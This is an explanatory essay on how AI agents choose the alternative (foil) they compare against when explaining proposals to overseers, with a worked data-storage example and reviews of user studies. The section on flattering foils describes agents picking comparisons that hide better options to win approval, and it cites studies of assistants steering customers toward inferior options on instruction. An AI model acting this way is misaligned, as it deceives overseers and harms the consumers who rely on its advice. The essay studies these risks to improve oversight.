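# Who chooses the foil when an AI agent explains a decision to its overseer

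## What a foil is and why it changes the explanation

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out, for instance by steering a ship or running a company's servers. Where a wrong action would do serious harm, an overseer, which may be a person or a body, often has to approve, refuse or correct what the agent proposes. Overseers want reasons before they decide. Most researchers who study explanation hold that a reason compares what happened with something else that could have happened, and so answers the question "why this rather than that?" They call this a contrastive explanation.

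The action being explained is the fact, and the alternative the explanation compares it with is the foil. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other, applies them to AI and gives an everyday example. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected the door to stay closed. It doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do that too.

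The philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives that could serve as foils for a question its contrast class. On his analysis, a why-question has the form "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where X is the contrast class, and whoever asks it takes for granted that P is true and the rest of X is false. Two people can use the same words and have different classes in mind. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) repeats a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who is supposed to have told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Sutton was comparing banks with other places to rob, while the journalist was presumably comparing robbing banks with not robbing them. An agent and its overseer can also have different classes in mind when the agent's planning software has worked out options that the overseer does not know about, or when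 the overseer knows of options that the software has not worked out.

### The Difference Condition

The right explanation of an action can change with the foil, even though the action's causes stay the same. Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with a race that Johnson wins at high altitude. If Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie runs badly in it, the altitude explains why Johnson won rather than Christie. If Williams is as good at altitude as Johnson, the altitude still helped Johnson to win, but it does not explain why he won rather than Williams, who had the same advantage.

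Lipton turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. It leaves out causes that the two histories share, however important they were. His example is fellow philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. The Monash invitation explains the choice if Oxford didn't invite him. If Oxford did, the Monash invitation was still a cause of his going, but it no longer explains why he went there rather than to Oxford.

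Lewis had a slightly different rule, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lipton objected that this accepts too many explanations, because the Monash invitation passes the test even when both universities sent invitations. This matters for oversight because an agent that recommends a supplier could satisfy Lewis's rule by citing that supplier's safety certificate, even though the certificate gives no reason to choose that supplier over a second one that holds the same certificate.

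Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are special. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", which would require a full explanation of each half. Lipton objected that people can answer the contrastive question without knowing most of the causes. *Contrastive Explanation* gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. A person who knows only that the creature in the picture has four wings can say why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, because a fly has two. To explain the label "bee" on its own, the same person would also need to know about the legs, the eyes and the stinger. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber made a narrower objection, which Miller also reports, that some why-questions come from plain curiosity and have no foil. That seems right, but it hardly applies to an overseer, who has to choose between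 letting the action go ahead and asking for something else.

Real cases usually involve several differences between fact and foil, and some may favour the fact and others the foil. Lipton's condition determines which considerations an explanation can include, but he left open how many it must include and how to treat those that favour the foil.

### "Why P rather than Q?" and "why P but Q?"

*Contrastive Explanation* separates two questions that people conflate in everyday speech. "Why P rather than Q?" concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q did not. The two could not both have happened, so Q, the foil, is hypothetical. "Why P but Q?" concerns two real situations, one in which P happened and another in which Q happened. Miller calls the second event a surrogate and reserves "foil" for the hypothetical alternative. Hilton (1991) asks why the United States dropped the atom bomb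 on Japan in 1945 but not on North Korea in 1951, which is a question of the second form. One answer is that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies.

Miller gives a formal version of Lipton's condition for "rather than" questions. The answer is a pair of lists. The first contains features of the actual situation that helped produce the fact, and the second contains the values those features would have needed to produce the foil. No item may appear in both lists, and the pair must include every difference that meets the test. In the bee and fly example, the first list is a stinger and four wings, and the second is no stinger and two wings. Six legs and five eyes are left out because both creatures have them. The foil must also be possible in the circumstances. If an overseer asks why the agent did not do something it could not have done, there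 is no difference to cite, and the agent should reply that the option was not available.

Overseers have good reason to ask "but" questions too, such as "why did you switch sites tonight but restore the backup in March?" The circumstances may have been different, or someone may have updated the agent since March. Miller knew of no AI work on such questions when he wrote, although he cites intensive-care clinicians who wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms and different diagnoses. But an overseer who must approve or refuse a pending action mostly needs the "rather than" question, because the alternatives to that action are still open.

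### Why overseers get contrastive explanations

A foil helps mainly because it cuts down the number of causes an explanation has to cover. A complete account of why anything happened is more than most people can take in. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long, yet its causal diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) measured how much a foil shortens explanations from belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs built around explicit goals, beliefs and plans. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you fetch your card?" has six parts, including the agent's preference for the kitchen over the coffee shop and the absence of Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine in her office. The answer to "why your own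 card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, which are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that to borrowing one. Winikoff also compared the two kinds of answer on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans and found the contrastive ones significantly shorter. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) describes a method with the same aim, in which a robot recounts only the differences between two plans.

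It is less certain that shorter answers improve oversight. Winikoff's test with human subjects gave some evidence that people prefer contrastive answers and trust the system more after hearing them. But it showed no clear benefit from giving an explanation, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on a real supervisory task in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. A collision-avoidance system proposes a course change, and a ship's officer either approves it or takes over control. The system scores each possible track by adding up seven costs, such as the risk of collision and the departure from the planned speed. It explains its proposal by naming the one cost on which the proposed track improves most on the foil. Four experienced officers tried a simulated version, which is enough only for early feedback. Their responses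 suggest that the comparisons help with understanding and are most valuable when several vessels are involved, but can add to the mental workload.

Lipton also argues that a foil makes an explanation more useful. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many things the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of those might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* points to the part that needs repair.

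### A storage fault at night

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of foil can matter. One night, an agent that looks after a company's data finds a fault in the main storage system. It proposes to fail over, or move the service to a duplicate site. The on-call engineer, who is the agent's overseer, must approve. She expects the usual remedy, restoring last night's backup. The agent could also leave the fault alone. There is a fourth option she has never heard of, which is to run the service read-only, so that users can look things up but change nothing, while replicas (live copies of the data held elsewhere) repair the damaged records.

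| Option | Outage (hours) | Records lost (thousands) | Cost (thousands of dollars) | Overseer's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail over to the backup site | 1 | 2 | 15 | 27 | 57 |
| Restore last night's backup | 2 | 20 | 1 | 41 | 101 |
| Leave it alone | 10 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 450 |
| Run read-only while replicas repair the data | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 61 |

Lower totals are better. The overseer gives an hour of outage a weight of 10, and a thousand lost records or a thousand dollars a weight of 1 each. The agent uses the same weights except that it gives an hour of outage 40, which is why it proposes to fail over. By the overseer's weights, running read-only is the best of the four options.

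Suppose the agent explains its proposal to fail over by comparing it with the backup. Failing over means one hour less of outage and 18,000 fewer lost records, but costs $14,000 more. On the overseer's weights, that is 10 + 18 − 14, an advantage of 14, and she approves. Compared with leaving the fault alone, failing over means nine hours less of outage and 48,000 fewer lost records for $15,000, an advantage of 90 + 48 − 15 = 123. She approves again, probably faster. If the agent uses the read-only option as the comparison instead, failing over saves half an hour of outage but loses 2,000 more records and costs $14,000 more. That is 5 − 2 − 14, a disadvantage of 11, and she refuses.

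All three explanations use correct figures, meet the Difference Condition, and give both the advantages and the drawbacks of failing over. Whether the overseer says yes or no depends only on the foil.

The case assumes that the agent reports the raw quantities and leaves her to weigh them. If it reported its own totals, failing over would beat all three foils, by 44, 393 and 4, and even the read-only comparison would give her no reason to object. The one-cost rule in the ship study would cause a similar problem, because she would hear only about the half hour of outage, the one point on which failing over beats running read-only. She therefore needs the right foil to catch the mistake, but it is not enough if the explanation leaves out the differences that favour that foil.

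The overseer is even worse off if she cannot tell which alternative the agent is comparing its choice with. "I propose to fail over because it limits the loss of records" is true if the alternative is the backup or doing nothing, but false if it is the read-only option. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a similar example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" satisfies someone who thought he would drink nothing, but not someone who thought he would have tea. They argue that any system that explains its decisions should make the foil explicit.

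### Who can set the foil

The agent can choose the foil, either from its own ranking of the options or by guessing what the overseer has in mind. The overseer can name one by asking "why not restore the backup?" If she asks only "why?", the agent has to infer the foil, much as people do for one another in the experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026). A fixed rule can also set the foil, for example by requiring every proposal to include a comparison with doing nothing. A third party, such as the system's designers, a regulator or a second reviewer, can also choose it.

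In practice, a single system or study may use several of these arrangements. The display that Jose and colleagues built shows two foils at once. The first is the ship's original route, which is set by a rule. For the second, the designers chose a type of manoeuvre that a seafarer would be likely to consider, such as a turn to port, and the planner found the optimal track of that type. Jose and colleagues note that other systems often leave the choice of type to the supervisor. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared a foil that the system predicted with one that the participant had entered and one drawn at random.

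In the storage case, the arrangement for choosing the foil determines whether the explanation mentions the read-only option. The overseer cannot ask about it, and a rule that always compares with doing nothing leaves it out. The agent could bring it up because the option is in its table, and a third party who knows the storage system might think of it.

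## Foils chosen by the agent

An agent that chooses its own foil needs a rule for doing so. Researchers have tried using the system's second-ranked option, the option the person probably has in mind, and an option drawn at random. An agent that gains from approval also has a reason to pick whichever option makes its proposal look best. In the storage case, the agent would compare its proposal with the read-only option if it used its own ranking, with the backup if it predicted what the engineer had in mind, and with doing nothing if it tried to make the proposal look as good as possible.

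### The runner-up

A runner-up foil is the option with the second-best score in the agent's own evaluation. The agent can find it from a list of scored options without knowing anything about the overseer. The storage agent scores failing over at 57 and running read-only at 61, so its foil is running read-only. The engineer then refuses, provided she sees the hours, records and dollars as well as the agent's totals.

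The rule is common for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) take the classifier's second most likely class as the foil. They then gather similar cases and train a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to separate the foil class from everything else. The explanation consists of the tests that lead to the foil class and that the original case did not share. On three standard data sets, about flowers, diabetes and heart disease, the explanations contained 1.33 tests on average, and the trees agreed closely with the classifiers. The experiments involved no users. The researchers accept that the second most likely class may not be the contrast a user wants, and suggest that users could name the foil or that the system could learn from their feedback.

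Their method also has to choose a branch of the tree, because several may end in the foil class and the explanation can use only one. They take the nearest, which gives the shortest explanation, but they warn that it may cover only a few cases or classify them badly. An agent has the same problem with actions. "Restore a backup" could mean last night's backup or last week's, so an agent could name a good kind of option but compare its proposal with a poor version of it. The planner in the ship study avoided this by finding the optimal track for the type of manoeuvre it used as a foil.

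The main argument for using the runner-up as the foil is that a small disagreement about values is most likely to reverse a close decision. Suppose the agent's total for each option is within *e* points of the overseer's. Then any option she prefers to the proposal must be less than 2*e* points behind it by the agent's totals, since each of the two totals can be off by at most *e*. If *e* is small, every option she might prefer has a total close to the proposal's.

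This gives little assurance in the storage case, where the two sets of totals differ by 30 to 300 points. The read-only option comes second anyway because it does fairly well on every measure. With the figures in the table, the agent prefers to fail over whenever it weights an hour of outage above 32, and the read-only option is second at every such weight.

The rule can fail when another option is nearly identical to the proposal. Suppose the company also rents a second duplicate site, which works as well as the first but costs $2,000 more to use. The agent's total for the second site is 59, which pushes the read-only option into third place. The agent would then explain why it chose one duplicate site over the other, and the engineer would approve the cheaper one. Designers could require the runner-up to be a different kind of action, but they would have to decide in advance which actions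 count as different.

An agent built on a language model may not have a ranking at all. If asked, it can describe a second choice, but it may not have considered that choice before making the proposal. One way to get a rough ranking is to give the model the same decision many times and count its answers. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this to find out which of two options a customer-service assistant recommends when nobody has told it what to promote. In their airline refund example, the model gave the same answer in all 20 samples. With more than two options, a result like that would show the model's first choice but not its second.

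### The predicted foil

A predicted foil is the alternative the agent expects the overseer to have in mind. The agent needs a model of how the overseer, or people like her, would choose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues built a system that works this way for *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The system recommends one of seven exercises for a fictional person. Its foil is the exercise *y*, other than the one it recommends, with the highest value of

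*w*ₕ · *g*(*x*, *y*)

Here *g*(*x*, *y*) is a list of numbers that describes how well exercise *y* fits person *x* in intensity, goals and preferences. The weights *w*ₕ represent how much ordinary people care about each of these.

To estimate the weights, Buçinca and colleagues asked 20 people to choose exercises for five characters each. Each choice implied that the person preferred one exercise to six others, so the 100 choices gave 600 comparisons. On data held back from training, the model picked the preferred exercise of a pair 69% of the time. People's choices varied a lot, which limits how well a single model of the average person can do. A model of one overseer might do better if she had made enough past decisions to train it. Where a profession has written guidelines, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the recommended action as the foil, since a practitioner would probably expect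 it.

The predicted foil is often the runner-up. In 1,000 generated cases, the two rules chose the same exercise 62.7% of the time. They differ in the storage case, where the engineer has the backup in mind. An explanation that uses the predicted foil answers the question she would have asked, but she approves the failover without learning of the read-only option.

This happens because the agent predicts what she has in mind. If it instead applied the formula to every option in its table using her weights, the foil would be the read-only option, which has the best total, even though she could not have thought of it. The two methods were less likely to give different predictions in the exercise task, where people chose from a list of all seven options. When an overseer doesn't know all the options, it matters a great deal whether the agent predicts what she would say or what she would choose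 from the full list.

Winikoff concludes from his experiments that the foil needs to match what the user expected, and suggests asking the user to specify it. Having a language model infer the foil may be a poor substitute for asking, because *Why Someone Asked "Why"* found that models differ from one another, and from people, in how they infer foils.

### A foil drawn at random

A random foil requires only a list of options and a fair draw. The storage agent has three alternatives to failing over, so the read-only option has a one-in-three chance of being drawn. Neither the overseer's expectations nor the agent's ranking affects the draw.

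The agent can still influence the result if it writes the list. Adding ten poor options would reduce the chance of drawing the read-only one from 1 in 3 to 1 in 13. Long lists cause the same problem even when no one intends to mislead. Buçinca and colleagues point out that almost any exercise on their list would do a person some good, whereas a treatment drawn at random from all of medicine would usually be useless for the patient and waste the clinician's attention. Random foils therefore seem practical only where someone other than the agent has narrowed the list to reasonable options.

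### An experiment that compared the rules

Buçinca and colleagues compared predicted foils, random foils and foils that participants supplied themselves. Their system has four modules. The task model recommends an exercise, which is the fact, and the human model supplies the foil. For each feature, the contrast module subtracts the foil's weighted score from the fact's, using weights learned from a kinesiology expert. A positive difference means that the recommended exercise is better on that feature. The presentation module, GPT-4, turns the differences into prose and adds background facts, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

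One of the characters is Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system shows resistance training as the choice many people would make, but recommends pilates. It explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 after removing those who rushed, took very long breaks or seemed not to understand the task. Each person answered five questions alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The conditions were:

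- no AI
- a one-sided explanation, which gave reasons for the recommended exercise and mentioned no alternative
- a comparison with the predicted foil
- a comparison with a random foil, presented in the same way
- a comparison with the participant's own choice, which he or she entered before seeing the recommendation. If the two matched, the participant got a one-sided explanation.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It answered 10 of the 14 questions correctly (71.4%). People working alone get about 30% right.

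| Condition | Later score without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Participant's own choice as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | not applicable |

The later score is the share of the last five questions that participants answered correctly, adjusted for how well they did on the first five. All three groups that saw a foil scored significantly higher than the group without AI, but the group with one-sided explanations did not. The group shown the predicted foil also scored significantly higher than the group with one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), by 0.08, or less than half a question out of five. It scored higher than the group shown a random foil too, but not significantly (p = 0.09). The group that chose its own foils did not differ significantly from either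 the predicted-foil group or the group with one-sided explanations.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people learn more from a comparison with a likely human answer than from a one-sided case for the recommendation, but only weak evidence that predicting the foil works better than picking one at random. The benefit also varied among participants. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking averaged 0.52 with the predicted foil, while those who scored low averaged 0.42.

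Participants who were asked for their own choice first felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI than participants who saw a predicted foil. This could matter for an overseer who reviews proposals all day, although how people felt was a poor guide to how they performed. Feeling competent did not correlate with learning, and people who felt more connected to the AI were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

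### When the AI was wrong

An overseer's main job is to stop bad proposals, so the last column of the table matters more for oversight than the learning scores. It shows how often participants' answers matched the AI's suggestion when that suggestion was wrong. None of the foils significantly reduced this share compared with the one-sided explanation. On these questions, participants with AI support chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

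Foils might still help people catch errors, despite this result. When the simulated AI was meant to err, it recommended the wrong answer that the human model rated most likely, and the predicted foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Neither was the right exercise, so a participant who compared the two carefully and took the better one would still have got the question wrong. The engineer is in a similar position when the agent compares failing over with the backup, because the best option is missing from the comparison.

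Buçinca and colleagues offer this as a reason their foils failed to reduce overreliance, even though earlier studies had found that a second opinion sometimes does. They leave it to future work to test a foil that is better than the recommendation. They also note that people were likely to make the same mistakes as the simulated AI, which may have made those mistakes harder to spot.

The result for the group that supplied its own foils is harder to explain away. Some of these participants presumably started with the right answer, and the system then gave them reasons to prefer the AI's wrong one. GPT-4 was instructed to explain why the recommended exercise was better. It could acknowledge the foil's advantages in an opening sentence, but the bullet points could only list advantages of the recommendation.

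Other researchers had found that people who decide before seeing the AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong, but deciding first gave no such protection here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at the participant's own choice was more persuasive than a general one. The rate of 0.59 includes participants whose first answer was wrong as well as those whose first answer was right, so we can't tell from it how often the system led someone to abandon a correct choice. But it suggests that a good foil may not help much if the explanation is written to defend the proposal.

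In another early experiment, reported in *Contrastive Explanation for Machine Learning*, Robeer (2018) also found that contrastive explanations made people more willing to act on the system's decision than non-contrastive ones did. The 121 participants preferred the contrastive explanations too. Robeer counts their persuasiveness as an advantage, but for oversight it is one only if people become more willing to accept good proposals and no more willing to accept bad ones.

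A foil can also attract people who reject the proposal. Participants in the exercise study who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to choose the foil if they had seen it than if they had received a one-sided explanation without it. Random foils attracted participants at about the same rate as predicted ones. If this carries over to oversight, an engineer who turns down the failover after a comparison with the backup will tend to restore the backup, despite having other options. The agent's choice of foil would then affect what she does after refusing as well as how likely she is to refuse.

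Learning is still useful to an overseer, because someone who understands the task better may later spot a bad proposal or cope when the agent is out of service. But the experiment measured learning with questions that people answered alone, a few minutes after the lesson, and the participants were online workers with no special knowledge of exercise. They also had the full list of options in front of them, so the study did not cover an overseer who has to judge a proposal without knowing what else the agent could have done.

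### Menus from a deployed agent

Agents already in use often present several options and ask the user to choose, which makes each option a possible foil for the others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies why Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, stopped in 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches. Requests for approval or confirmation before an action accounted for 11%.

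A menu gives an overseer more alternatives to compare than a single foil does. If the storage agent listed all four of its options with their figures, the engineer would find the read-only one. If it listed only the failover and the backup, she would be no better off than with a predicted foil, because the agent would still have chosen the contrast class.

Anthropic's figures measure how often the agent offers a choice, but not whether the lists of options were good or left out better ones. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The data also come from one product, used overwhelmingly for software. The most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that users can have information the agent lacks.

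The agent's decision to stop and ask is also becoming more important. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are still watching. But in a session with automatic approval, the user may see no alternatives to an action unless the agent decides to ask. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and that product features may explain some of this pattern.

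### The flattering foil

So far the agent has had no stake in the overseer's answer, but it might have one if, for example, its training rewarded approved proposals. An agent that wants approval would pick the foil that its proposal beats by the widest margin on the overseer's weights. In the storage case, that foil is doing nothing. If the agent wanted her to catch its mistakes, it would instead pick the option that does best on her weights, which is running read-only.

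To do this well, the agent needs to estimate the overseer's weights, much as a helpful agent would to find the option she would choose from the full list. Better models of overseers could therefore improve explanations or make them more manipulative, depending on the agent's goal. In the storage case, the agent doesn't need a good estimate, because leaving the fault alone looks terrible on almost any weights.

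A comparison with inaction may look too easy, and an overseer might ask for a more demanding one. The agent can then use the backup as the foil. Because this is the predicted foil, it looks like an honest attempt to answer her question, but it still lets the agent avoid mentioning the read-only option. She cannot tell from one explanation whether the agent was trying to be helpful or trying to win. Someone with access to the agent's full table could look for a pattern over many decisions, such as foils that regularly lose by a wide margin while closer competitors go unmentioned.

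The nearest evidence comes from assistants that advise consumers. Jiang and colleagues used 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They first found out which option a model recommended on its own, then told it to persuade the customer to take the other. In one example, a customer can choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. The assistant normally recommends the refund. When told to promote the voucher, it cites the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

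Fourteen of the 15 models went along with such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the less suitable option rose from 13.9% with no instruction to 54.1% with a plain one. It reached 69.3% when the instruction also promised points for success and told the model to reason about what the customer wanted and feared. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that participants chose the inferior option at least fivefold. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful.

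How an assistant describes an option may matter more than whether it shows that option first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue, a fifth of which was secretly marked as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people, the share rose to 61.2%.

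Only 22.3% of the participants who used the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. This suggests that telling overseers "the agent chose this comparison" would not protect them much. The parallel is loose, though, because the chatbot could use any persuasive technique, not just selective comparison. Salvi and colleagues also picked the sponsored books at random, so a person who chose one did not necessarily end up with a worse book.

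*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) isolates the choice of comparison more cleanly, in a small simulation without human participants. An assistant asks a simulated shopper which of two product features matters more. A separate recommender, which doesn't know which product is sponsored, then uses the answer to choose between two products. In one example, the products are headphones and the assistant asks about comfort and battery life. One pair is much more comfortable, both have the same battery life, and the question omits the feature on which the other pair is better. Two shoppers can both truthfully answer "comfort" even if one of them cares most about the omitted feature, and the recommender gives both the comfortable pair.

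Across 40 cases, neutral questions led to the sponsored product in 40%. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, this rose to 70%. The change made the outcome worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none. But when he told the assistant only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that it should stay helpful, nothing changed, and it asked about both important features in 39 of the 40 cases. The simulation shows that a selective comparison can harm the shopper, but gives no evidence that a mild incentive is enough to produce one. It remains open whether a stronger incentive, such as long training for approval, would do so. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Williams and others in which models trained on favourable human feedback learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate.

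Li also had a language model review 20 of the conversations in which the assistant had asked a slanted question. The model judged all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, but marked all 20 as failures when it checked whether the question had covered the important trade-off. A reviewer of an agent's proposals could miss the same problem by checking only the stated comparison and not what it left out. In the simulation, asking a second, neutral question in the doubtful cases reduced the shoppers' average loss to what it would have been if the first question had been neutral. The second question was necessary in 60% of the slanted cases.

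## Foils set by the overseer's question

An overseer who asks "why not restore the backup?" sets the foil herself. The agent then has to compare its proposal with restoring the backup, even if another comparison would make the proposal look better. To answer such a question, the agent must work out what would happen if it took the overseer's alternative, which usually means making a second plan.

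In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 participants about plans in three settings, and classed 151 of them (89.9%) as contrastive questions about a particular choice. In these, participants most often asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out (75 questions). They also asked why it used one action rather than another (35) and why it left an action out (17). The researchers put the questions into a standard form to count them, so we can't tell from the figures how many participants spelled out the "rather than" part.

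### From a question to a second plan

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. It works from a model, which lists the available actions, what each one requires and what each one changes. Krarup and colleagues answer "why not X?" by adding X to the model and running the planner again:

1. The user picks a standard question from a menu, such as "why is action A not used, rather than being used?", and fills in the action.
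2. The system turns the foil into a constraint and adds it to the model. Any plan that solves the restricted model also solves the original one.
3. The same planner solves the restricted model.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan works in the original model.
5. The interface displays both plans with their costs, and highlights the actions that differ.
6. The user stops, or asks another question about either plan.

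In the running example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets around a warehouse. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets and the job takes 20 minutes. Tom passes the shelf holding the second pallet, so a user might ask why he doesn't pick it up. The system creates a marker that becomes true only when Tom loads that pallet, and adds the marker to the goal. The planner must then find a plan in which Tom loads it, and the new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom first has to prepare the destination shelf, which a robot can't do while holding a pallet, and Jerry waits about 11 minutes for Tom to get out of his way.

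The user has to work out that reason from the two lists of actions. Some participants in a later study of the system wanted more, such as the logic behind each decision or a visual display of what the robots were doing.

A new plan can also meet the constraint without properly testing the user's suggestion. If the user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner sends him to set it up and then continues much as before, which takes three extra minutes. Nothing else in the plan depends on shelf 4. Krarup and colleagues devised a stricter constraint that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal, and the resulting plan takes nine extra minutes. A user who sees only one of these figures could easily misjudge the suggestion.

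Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, often have no explicit plan to revise. They have a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation, which typically rests on a learned value for each action. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's question into a second policy. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it reaches a wall and then up. The values for the foil policy are

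*Q*_f(*s*, *a*) = *Q*_t(*s*, *a*) + *Q*_I(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*_t(*s*, *a*) is the value the agent has learned for action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*_I is a bonus for the actions the user asked about. The bonus is large enough to make the agent prefer those actions near its present position, but it fades with distance, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy. The system simulates both policies and translates the results into terms a user can follow, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster". It then reports the consequences that occur under only one policy.

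The bonus encourages the simulated agent to follow the user's route but does not force it to. The agent can take a small detour if that brings a higher long-term reward, which makes the comparison fairer than if it had to follow the route exactly even when it led to a bad outcome. Van der Waa and colleagues also asked 82 people which of several sample explanations helped them most, and the participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action. But the contrastive samples used the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil, so the survey did not test explanations that answered the participants' own questions.

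Both methods need the question in a form that software can process. Krarup and colleagues require the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, including the names of actions and objects. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* describes a 2026 system in which one language model translates the user's own wording into the formal language of the planning software, and another turns the formal answer into prose that the user can question further. The planning software still works out the alternative, which is useful because a language model alone could write a plausible answer to "why not X?" without making a second plan.

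### Impossible, worse or better

The second round of planning can show that X is impossible, worse than the original proposal, or better than it.

If X is impossible, the agent's most useful answer is to name the obstacle. The storage agent might reply that last night's backup is corrupted, which the engineer could check. But a planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions at random and gave the planner a time limit for each, usually three minutes. It found no plan for 86 of them but did not prove any of those impossible. In such a case, the agent should tell its overseer that it found no way to do X in the time it had, since she may want to give it longer.

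If X is possible but worse, the agent reports the differences. In each test problem, answering the typical question took less than four seconds longer than making the original plan. To test how the planner handles a series of questions, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of the problems with all 12 constraints in place.

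An overseer's question can improve the agent's search as well as her understanding, because X sometimes turns out better than the original plan. A constraint only removes plans from consideration, so if the restricted model yields a better plan, the planner must have missed it the first time. This happened with many of the harder test problems, even though the questions were random and did not target weaknesses in the original plans. In the most extreme case, the new plan was about a third shorter than the original.

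An option can also be better by the overseer's standards but worse by the agent's, as with running read-only. Even if the engineer knew to ask about it, the agent would report that it is worse than failing over, and she would need the raw figures to see that she disagrees.

### Foils that name only part of a plan

Overseers rarely have a complete alternative in mind. The engineer might say "take the service offline, then restore a backup" without saying which backup to use or when to warn users. Researchers call this a partial foil. It consists of some actions and any constraints on their order that matter. Every plan that contains those actions and meets those constraints fits the foil, so an overseer can refer to many plans with a short question.

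This affects how much the agent has to show. To show that the engineer's idea is workable, it needs to find one plan in the set that works. To show that the idea is impossible, it has to rule out every plan in the set. To show that the idea is worse than failing over, it has to compare failing over with the best plan in the set.

In *RADAR-X* (2022), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planning assistant that accepts partial foils. In their example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire. The chief dislikes the proposed plan and asks for one that sends small engines, sends big engines, posts on social media and then addresses the press. The assistant's model does not allow this combination because the two kinds of engine can't both go, and because the press will pick up the social media post, which replaces a separate address.

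The assistant treats the question as a sign that the chief's model of the task differs from its own. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the chief's model that would rule out every plan fitting the foil. Here one correction is enough, so the assistant explains only that posting on social media rules out the separate address to the press. This keeps the answer short, but the chief doesn't learn about the problem with the engines, which he will run into if he drops the social media post and asks again.

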